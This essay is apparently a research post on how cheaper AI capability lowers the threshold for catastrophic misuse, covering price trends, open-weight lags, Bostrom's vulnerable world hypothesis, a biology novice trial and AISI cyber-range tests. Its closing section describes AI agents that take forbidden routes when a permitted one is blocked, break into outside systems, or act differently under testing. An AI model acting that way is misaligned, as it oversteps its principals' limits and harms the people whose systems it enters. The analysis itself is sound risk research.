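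To account for that improvement, Zhu used a *hedonic index*, which estimates how price depends on quality and then tracks the price of a fixed level of quality. Statisticians also use this method for computers and cars. On this index, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Epoch's figure of a 13-fold fall per year is equivalent to a 92% fall.

Epoch looks for the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while a hedonic index reflects prices across the whole market. Epoch's approach is closer to an entry threshold, because someone who wants a capability at the lowest cost can ignore the rest of the market. Epoch also counts the full cost of answering a question, whereas a price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses to answer.

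But a real attacker needs to complete a whole task, not just answer exam questions correctly. Zhu's data did not establish that the quality-adjusted price of completed tasks fell. It may have fallen, but the data don't justify assuming that finished work gets 13 times cheaper every year. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article similarly argued that real work also involves retries, checking and human approval, and that those costs probably fall more slowly.

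Zhu's index is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. He removed six anchors, the fixed reference points of his capability scale, because models may have seen the test material during training. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but under two of his methods the yearly decline in the cost of a given quality shrank by 0.40 to 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a main estimate of 0.51. Researchers can therefore agree on which models are best and still disagree widely on how fast quality is getting cheaper.

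### How long until others can afford it

A price trend gives a waiting time. If something costs K today, an actor can spend B, and the price falls g-fold a year, the actor can afford it after

T = ln(K/B) / ln g

years. Suppose an operation needs $1 million of AI use and a criminal group has $10,000. The price must fall 100-fold, which at Epoch's average rate takes ln 100 / ln 13, or about 1.8 years. The answer depends heavily on the estimate:

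| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Time for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, fast end | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slow end | 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| Zhu, price per token | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

A constant rate also misses that the threshold falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Suppose the quarterly decline slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, measured on a logarithmic scale, and then stays there. A 100-fold fall would take about 1.4 years, compared with 1.8 at a constant rate, but a 10,000-fold fall would take 4.2 years instead of 3.6. A well-funded criminal group would therefore gain a new capability sooner than the average rate suggests, and a lone attacker with very little money would gain it later.

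The formula applies only while money is the scarcest part of what someone needs to gain the capability. A company that sells access to its model can refuse a dangerous request no matter how much the user offers to pay.

### Models that anyone can download

That refusal stops mattering once somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model. People who run the model on their own machines have no account for a company to close, and they can remove many of the safeguards. The Decoder reports that leading open-weight models are also much cheaper to run than the top closed ones. Publishing a model lowers the threshold in a single step, rather than gradually as in Pilz's access effect.

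AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared open-weight and closed models on hacking skills. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier on the ECI by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. At its usual pace of 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points, so the four-month figure may understate how far behind open models are. The lag in months looks small just after the frontier jumps ahead, because the best closed models were at the open models' current level only recently.

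A later result points to a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, on an index of cyber skills, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because the two organisations used different tests.

All these figures depend on how the tests are set up. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that both Epoch's index and the US government's measure test models with simple standard tools instead of the specialised coding software that developers train them to use. The choice of benchmarks also changes the measured gap a great deal. About half a year is a reasonable estimate of the delay in benchmark scores, but the delay may be longer on the hardest tasks. The Decoder describes a joint British and American evaluation in which the Chinese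 model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading US models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with such tasks.

The delay also depends on what companies choose to publish, and it would grow if the developers of the best open-weight models kept their next ones private. Competitors can shorten it by *distillation*, training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. A thief who copied a closed model's parameters would get the whole model without paying for its training.

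The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking. A student model learns only from the answers it sees, and it may see few about offensive cyber work because US companies block many of those requests. If so, the companies' safeguards may slow the spread of these skills to competitors as well as stop individual users.

### A software capability that states could not keep scarce

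Governments have tried before to limit who could use powerful software. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, and the agency kept his method secret. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found the same method and soon published it.

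The United States then tried to control the software by classing strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. By then, MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version by scanning its printed source code. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

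The controls were meant to keep strong encryption from dangerous people, but they mainly affected ordinary users abroad. For years, American companies gave most foreign customers web browsers with deliberately weak encryption. Ordinary users accepted what came with the product, while anyone determined to have strong encryption could download it.

Encryption required nothing scarce enough for a government to control. The mathematics was public, an ordinary computer was sufficient, and one skilled programmer could write software for everyone else to use. Training a frontier AI model is much more like making nuclear material, since it requires controlled chips and a huge, visible site. But training produces a file, and if that file becomes public, recalling it would be as hard as recalling the encryption program PGP.

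Encryption differs from open-weight AI models in two important ways. Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so its history gives evidence about whether controls hold but little evidence about how much harm follows when they fail. Also, PGP ran on a home computer from the start, while the largest open-weight models need expensive chips. That hardware barrier may be short-lived, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

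## How does a lower entry threshold change the risk?

If a means of mass destruction spread as widely as encryption software did, nearly all its new owners would never use it, but the few who did might be enough to cause a disaster. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this danger by asking what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make.

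### "Easy nukes"

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb based on it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard instead discovers that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to build one.

Szilard can't keep the discovery secret for long. To persuade colleagues not to publish, he has to tell them why, which spreads the knowledge. If the US government bans nuclear physics, some of the dismissed physicists will work out why, and scientists abroad will make the discovery anyway. No one can remove all the glass, metal and batteries from the world either. In the optimistic version of the story, attackers destroy many cities and the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until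 nobody can build a bomb.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is that the urn contains at least one. More exactly, the hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate on vital security matters, and people have a wide range of motives. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

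Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but among billions of people a few would do it out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, even if it killed them. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people. One person with an easy nuke could not end civilisation, but thousands acting separately could destroy hundreds of cities.

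The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still count as a black ball. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years if the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release.

Nick Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. The hypothesis also covers dangers that don't require a low threshold, such as a weapon that gives two hostile states a strong reason to strike first. He concludes that protecting against the whole range of "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them, would require far more effective policing within states and far stronger governance between them.

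### Two earlier versions of the idea

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave an early warning of this kind in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He observed that 20th-century weapons had required rare materials, secret information or large-scale work. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to require only knowledge, which would make "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" possible for individuals and small groups. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, in which case an attacker wouldn't need a factory.

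Joy says we are lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose homemade bombs killed three people over 17 years, was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology* reports that Joy saw the Pugwash conferences on arms control as a model for addressing the problem, but thought they had started about 15 years too late. More than 25 years after his article, no individual has caused mass destruction with any of the three technologies he warned about. Either he expected the threshold to fall sooner than it has, or knowledge is less sufficient for causing such destruction than he assumed.

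The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put the idea as a joke, which he called "Moore's law of mad science". According to Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, it states that the IQ a person needs to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. The joke has an interesting mathematical consequence. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so few people have very high scores:

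| Minimum IQ | Share of people who reach it | Number in a world of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 250,000 |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |

Each step down the table takes 22.5 years. The number of capable people doubles about every four years during the first step and about every five and a half years during the second. A threshold that falls linearly can therefore make the number of capable people grow almost exponentially for decades. IQ is a poor measure of the real threshold, which includes money, materials and practice, but the same growth pattern occurs with any requirement if people's levels follow a bell curve and most people fall far short.

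### Many actors, each with a tiny chance

Suppose that N actors are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same independent chance p of causing one in a given year. The chance that one particular actor doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. So

P(at least one catastrophe in a year) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a million, the results are:

| Capable actors | Chance of a catastrophe per year |
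|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

Ten times as many actors means about ten times the risk, until a catastrophe is already likely and the increase slows. Here p is the chance that an actor tries to cause a catastrophe and succeeds. It differs from Bostrom's figure of one in a million, which is the share of people who would be willing to try.

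In this model, a good safety record is poor evidence of future safety. If the number of capable actors starts at 100 and grows tenfold a year, the risk of a catastrophe in each of the first five years is 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 9.5% and 63%. There is a 98.9% chance that the first three years pass without a catastrophe, and people could easily conclude from them that the fears were exaggerated.

### Where the assumptions fail

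Actors who follow the same recipe tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a method has a one in ten chance of working, and that if it works, each actor has a one in 100,000 chance of success per year. Each actor's average chance is then one in a million. With 100 actors, the yearly risk is about 0.01%, the same as if their chances were independent. With a million actors, it is about 10% instead of the 63% it would be if their chances were independent, because nine times out of ten the method doesn't work and they all fail. If a million capable actors all failed for a year, that would be strong evidence that the method doesn't work.

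Attackers' motives can also be linked. Bostrom expects that once one person had destroyed a city, many others would get the idea. Copycats wouldn't change the chance of a first attack, but they would raise the number of later ones. This increase matters most for weapons that destroy one city at a time.

The chance p also varies between actors, sometimes widely. Ten actors with a yearly chance of one in 1,000 are as dangerous as 10,000 actors with a chance of one in a million. Counting capable actors is therefore not enough to estimate the risk.

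Skill and intent may be related as well. People usually acquire rare skills over years in universities and laboratories, where colleagues may notice alarming behaviour and where they build careers they don't want to lose. This may filter out some dangerous people, though Kaczynski's case shows that it doesn't stop all of them. If it does filter out some, a falling threshold lets in others who never passed through the filter. If 100 experts each pose a yearly risk of one in 10 million, their total risk is 0.001%. Adding 9,900 newcomers who each pose a risk of one in a million makes the group 100 times as large and the total risk almost 1,000 times as high.

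People who want to do harm look for the means, so they would be among the first to acquire a capability once it was within reach. Risk might therefore jump early, then rise little as millions of people with no interest in doing harm became capable too.

Nobody has measured p for any catastrophic weapon, so the model can't give a forecast. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* raises the same problem with arguments of this type, which give a reason for risk to rise but not the size of the increase.

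### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it spent years trying to make biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, its biological attacks killed nobody. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than nerve gas could have killed. Bostrom adds that Al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons and, like Aum, would probably have used them.

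One explanation for such failures is a lack of hands-on skill, or *tacit knowledge*, such as recognising healthy cells by sight. Another is the difficulty of organising a secret group, which has to recruit specialists, divide the work and find its own mistakes without outside help. If these are the real obstacles, improving the available written instructions will do little to raise the number of capable actors.

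AI might weaken the second obstacle more than the first. AI Impacts notes that large projects have always needed many people's labour, which hinders projects that most people would refuse to join or would try to stop. If AI systems do the labour, a few people may be enough to carry out such a project.

The Aum cult may instead have failed because it lacked specific expert advice, which a good AI model could supply. One group's failure can't show whether it lacked practice or advice, but an experiment with many novices can provide some evidence.

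### A trial with laboratory novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests.

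Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded in all three core tasks, which was the main measure. The difference was not significant. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have lowered novices' success rate or more than doubled it.

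With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The result is therefore much better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

In the many-actors model, even a 2.6-fold increase in success would raise the risk at most 2.6-fold, whereas going from 100 capable actors to a million raises it about 6,000-fold. The AI models in the trial had nowhere near that large an effect on work that some novices could already do with the internet. The trial can't show what happens on harder tasks, where unaided novices never succeed and any success would be new.

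The details only partly support the argument from tacit knowledge. Specialists had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on practised skill, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it. Many more participants failed at molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Better models may stop making these errors. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

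Participants may also have used the models badly. Despite four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. But heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The trial's biggest limitation is that it ran from June to August 2025, with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only six weeks in. Since then METR's time horizon has grown from about three hours to about a working week, but it is based on software tasks, which may be a poor guide to laboratory help. Hong's team warns against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI. The trial could also overstate the risk, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, hide their work or join the steps into one project, as a real attacker would.

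### Attacks with no physical step

A cyberattack requires no manual skill, and an AI model can carry one out itself instead of teaching someone how. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with a planned chain of weaknesses. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes one range, "The Last Ones", as a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts without login details and has to steal some, then move from machine to machine.

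In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack in "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 also completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

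Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be chance. The change over a longer period is much clearer. AISI, quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, said that the best models from two years earlier could barely complete beginner tasks, while Mythos Preview could do things that would take human professionals days.

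These networks were easier targets than a well-defended company. AISI says that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model isn't penalised for setting off alerts. The tests also begin with the attacker already inside the network, and AISI's staff explicitly directed the model to attack. The results show that AI can do much of the skilled labour of a network attack, but not that a novice could use the same model to steal money from a bank.

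The laboratory trial is also hard to compare with the cyber ranges, because Hong's team measured what novices achieved with AI, while AISI tested AI that experts had set up. A fairer comparison would test novices using AI on a cyber range.

Far more people are willing to hack a company than to destroy a city. Bostrom mentions that extortion, ideology and curiosity already motivate hackers. If 10,000 people gained the ability to hack companies and 1% of them used it each year, we would expect 100 attacks a year. The chance of at least one attack would then be practically 100%, so expected damage would be a more useful measure of the risk. It depends on the number of attacks and how much damage each one does.

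How soon so many people could run these attacks depends partly on open-weight models, which have recently been about half a year behind the most capable models. AISI cautions that the past gap is not a basis for predicting whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Could policing keep up?

Bostrom estimates that a government facing a black ball would cut the risk by only 5% or 10% if it halved the apocalyptic residual, the group of people who want to use the technology. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers a future technology would need to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number is between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing people prevents devastation only if the required number lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of one tenfold range, and there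 are four such ranges, so the chance of this is about 7.5%.

In the many-actors model, by contrast, halving N roughly halves the risk as long as the risk is small. The estimates differ because Bostrom considers a technology so easy to use that anyone who wants to can. He agrees that screening the people who work with a technology could reduce the risk meaningfully for several years while it still requires rare expertise or equipment. Measures aimed at people are therefore most useful before the threshold has fallen far.

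For the later stage he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

Such a system would need to be extraordinarily accurate. If each of 8,000 willing people could end civilisation alone, catching 99.9% of them would leave eight. To have a 90% chance of catching them all, the system would need a miss rate no higher than one in 76,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the population, that would be 8 million innocent people, a thousand for every real attacker. Policing works much better against weapons that destroy one city at a time, since every attack it stops saves a city.

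Surveillance on this scale could also help a dictator stay in power. Bostrom acknowledges that even a system on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", but he argues that a black ball might give only hours or days of warning, too little time to build one. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls the history of the Stasi and the KGB and doubts any benefit would justify the harm. He still thinks it worth asking whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, with outside oversight and the work split between independent bodies with different motives, though this is so far a research question without a design.

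Nielsen also points out that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense, because it covers every technology that anyone might ever invent. The opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is just as hard to test, yet many people treat it as obvious. To show how a vulnerable world could look safe, he imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and the first to understand the chemistry could set the planet alight. He has checked the chemistry only roughly.

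He adds that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire does less harm in a city with firefighters and fire-resistant buildings. The world may therefore be able to tolerate a low entry threshold if its defences are good enough. Bostrom likewise accepts that protective technology can end a period of vulnerability.

A hypothesis this uncertain is a weak basis for constant surveillance of everyone, but a much better one for cheap, narrow measures. Bostrom suggests starting with some of these, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and closer tracking of key materials and equipment.

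### The few who keep access

Restricting a dangerous capability usually leaves it with governments and large companies. Joy quotes a passage by Kaczynski about a future in which machines do all the work and a "tiny elite" controls them. The elite would no longer need other people, and if it were ruthless it might decide to kill them. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but sees some merit in this reasoning. Bostrom also worries that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system.

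The Cold War shows how much risk two actors can create. Bostrom cites an estimate that the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union was more than 50%. Spread evenly over the roughly 40 years in which both had the bomb, that is a risk of more than 1.7% a year. It would take about 17,000 actors to create that much risk if each posed a one-in-a-million risk per year. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, believe the risk of nuclear war was always very low.

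Whether restriction reduces the risk depends on how far the threshold would otherwise fall. Suppose restriction leaves ten capable actors, while without it a million would each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Each of the ten would need a yearly chance of about 9.5% for the group to be as dangerous as the million. If only 10,000 actors would have had the capability, the ten would match their risk with a yearly chance of just 0.1% each. The case for restriction is strong when almost anyone could soon use a weapon, and much weaker when a few thousand people could and the restriction gives a government new power over its rivals or its citizens. This comparison counts only catastrophes, not lesser abuses of power, so it makes restriction look somewhat better than it is.

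## What changes when attackers, or the technology itself, can adapt?

The many-actors model treats each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe as fixed. Real attackers change their plans when something gets in their way, so that chance depends on the defences and on what the attackers know about them.

Earthquakes and valve failures are *static* hazards, meaning that they don't respond to defences. Strengthening a building in one city doesn't make an earthquake in another city more likely, and a valve doesn't become more likely to fail just because its backup is under repair. If a valve has failed once in 10,000 uses, an engineer can reasonably expect the same rate next year. But a burglar who finds a new lock on the front door may try a window, and last year's count of front-door burglaries is then a poor guide to where the next burglary will happen.

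### Two targets

Suppose an attacker can strike one of two targets, worth 100 and 60, and an attack on either has a 50% chance of success. The attacker chooses the first, so the defender's expected loss is 50. The defender then hardens that target, which cuts the chance of success to 10%. The expected loss falls to 10 if the attacker doesn't react, but only to 30 if the attacker switches to the second target.

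Half of the hardening is wasted if the attacker can switch targets. Once the chance of success at the first target is down to 30%, both targets have an expected loss of 30, and protecting the first further doesn't reduce the loss because the attacker will choose the second. If the defender can move some of the protection to the second target, the best split leaves the chance of success at 22.5% for the first and 37.5% for the second, with an expected loss of 22.5 at either.

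| Defence | Static hazard, equally likely to strike either target | Attacker who always strikes the first target | Attacker who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| All on the first target | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Best split against switching | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

The best plan against a static hazard therefore differs from the best plan against an attacker who switches. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reached the same conclusion for a more general problem. They found that a defender should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good when the threat is chance, but should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site when the threat is a strategic opponent.

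When attackers can switch targets, the benefit of protecting one target depends on how much they could destroy by attacking another. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, used estimates of potential property losses from terrorism in ten American urban areas. New York's estimated loss was $413 million, and the next highest was Chicago's, at $115 million. Perfectly protecting New York alone would cut the loss from a single attack by 72%, even though the attacker would switch to Chicago. In a hypothetical system whose top three targets were worth 719, 712 and 705, protecting the most valuable one would cut the loss by only 1%.

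Adaptive attackers are sometimes easier to defend against than random strikes. Bier and Gutfraind measured the share of a system's total value that protection saves, averaged over protecting one to ten targets. For the ten cities, protection saved 53% against an attacker who picks the best undefended target and less than 9% against a random strike, because the defender can expect the attacker to prefer New York and protect it first. In the system of similar targets, protection saved less against the attacker (2.5%) than against a random strike (5.9%).

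That advantage disappears if the defender misjudges what the attacker wants. In another of their examples, the defender protects the airport with the most departures, Chicago's, but this achieves nothing because the attacker cares about city population and would have struck Los Angeles anyway.

Real attackers sometimes switch targets or methods. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased other hostage-taking and assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Enders found that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one. But studies of ordinary crime prevention find that crime moves elsewhere in only a minority of cases, and nearby places benefit about as often.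 An organised group with a political aim may have more reason to look for another target than an opportunistic thief. If the attacker in the two-target example had a one in four chance of switching, hardening the first target would leave an expected loss of 15, compared with 10 if the attacker never switched and 30 if they always did.

### Why past frequencies mislead

Engineers developed *probabilistic risk assessment* for systems such as nuclear reactors. The US Department of Homeland Security later applied a version of it to terrorism, which multiplies three estimates:

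risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × damage if it does

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that this can direct money to the wrong defences. They invented a record of about 2,100 attacks of two types, carried out by elite and ordinary attackers:

| | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
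|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works better for both groups, but type A looks four times as likely to succeed in the bottom row, only because the elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who sees only that row will spend the budget on stopping type A. If the new defences push everyone to type B and each group's success rate with it stays the same, the number of successful attacks rises from 615 to about 1,030. The bottom row is an accurate record of past attacks, but it depends on which type each group chose, and the defence changes those choices.

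Publishing an estimate can also make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking may avoid the top two, since the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, since they probably won't work. The middle attack then becomes the most likely.

Secrecy doesn't remove the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox give an example in which plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. Plan B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so under the formula the best option is to defend against B alone, which saves 540,000 lives on average. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't,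 defending against both plans saves more, an average of 576,000 lives.

Brown and Cox were responding to a 2010 article by Ezell and colleagues, who hold that every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows, and that this is as true of terrorism as of natural hazards. Ezell and Collins replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) quote the letter and answer that analysts can't take account of facts they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

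They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice. For that, they cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts' political forecasts were slightly less useful than random guesses. His research covers political events in general, so it's only indirect evidence about estimates of terrorism.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since Brown and Cox recommend modelling the attacker's decisions. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) sets out one way to do this. The defender writes down what the attacker seems to want and believe, then works out which attack would best serve those aims against each possible defence. The chance of an attack is then a result of the analysis and changes with the defence. This method would have predicted the switch in the two-target example,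 but it wouldn't have helped the defender who protected the Chicago airport, because it still relies on a good guess about the attacker's aims.

### Bacteria, viruses and the cost of adapting

Things without minds can adapt. Some bacteria in a large population carry chance mutations that help them survive a drug. The drug kills the others, and the survivors multiply.

In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, researchers grew the gut bacterium *E. coli* on a large plate with bands of the antibiotic ampicillin, increasing from 2 to 250 times the dose that stopped the original strain. The bacteria reached the strongest band within nine days, and their resistance rose more than 400-fold. A test on the original strain would have correctly found that ampicillin worked, but within days that result no longer applied to the strain's descendants.

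Resistance to one drug doesn't always bring resistance to others. *In Vitro Microevolution and Co-Selection Assessment of Florfenicol Impact on Escherichia coli* describes a similar experiment in which bacteria adapted within ten days to the strongest band of another antibiotic, florfenicol. They also became harder to kill with most of the other drugs tested, but their resistance to colistin and neomycin didn't change.

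A change that helps an organism in one way can harm it in another. The best-known example is the myxoma virus, which Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, usually within 10 to 12 days, so mosquitoes had little time to carry it to new hosts. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* recounts that slightly milder strains dominated within two years. They still killed 90–99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly.

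*Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* describes how the biologists Roy Anderson and Robert May explained this. Strains of intermediate virulence spread best, because a strain has less time to spread if it kills the rabbit too fast or if the rabbit's immune system quickly clears it.

Deadly germs don't always become mild, as the later history of the myxoma virus shows. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) reports that most strains from 1951 to 1980 killed between 60% and 95% of laboratory rabbits. Meanwhile, wild rabbits evolved resistance. By the 1990s, some strains were killing laboratory rabbits faster than the original virus had, by causing their immune systems to collapse. Kerr and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the virus had adapted to the rabbits' resistance.

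The trade-off also took effect too late to protect the first rabbits infected. The original virus killed tens of millions of rabbits, perhaps hundreds of millions, within a few months. Evolution may eventually limit how deadly a pathogen is, but a forecaster can't count on that limit in the first outbreak, when the harm may be greatest.

### AI systems that look for another route

When a step fails, most software does nothing useful, but an AI agent (an AI system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal) can try something else. Developers want this ability because almost any long task includes obstacles such as a missing file, a broken tool or a plan that doesn't work, and an agent that gave up at the first one would have a short time horizon. We should therefore expect agents to become more adaptive as their time horizons grow.

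The same ability can take an agent past a limit that its developer meant to be final. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for finishing a task and 10 for reporting that it couldn't. The permitted route is blocked, and a forbidden one has a 40% chance of working. The forbidden route is worth 40 points on average and stopping is worth 10, so an agent that maximises its points will take the forbidden route, even without hostility towards anyone. Similarly, a satnav may send lorries through a quiet village when the main road closes because its instructions don't take the disturbance into account.

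An average penalty of more than 30 points for breaking the rule would make stopping the better choice. If monitoring catches only one violation in five, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed 150 points. Today's agents don't usually calculate explicit scores like these, but developers train them partly by rewarding success. If the reward doesn't depend on how an agent succeeded, training can strengthen forbidden methods along with permitted ones.

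In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

A good test result may not predict how an agent will behave later. If the permitted route works throughout the test, the agent has no reason to look for another, so the test doesn't show what the agent would do if that route were blocked. In real use, the agent may also have more time, more tools or a larger budget, all of which open new routes. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each.

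Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Suppose an agent breaks its limits in one of every 1,000 tasks where it gets stuck. A test with 300 such tasks has a 74% chance of finding no violations. If customers then give the agent a million tasks and it gets stuck in 1% of them, we would expect ten violations.

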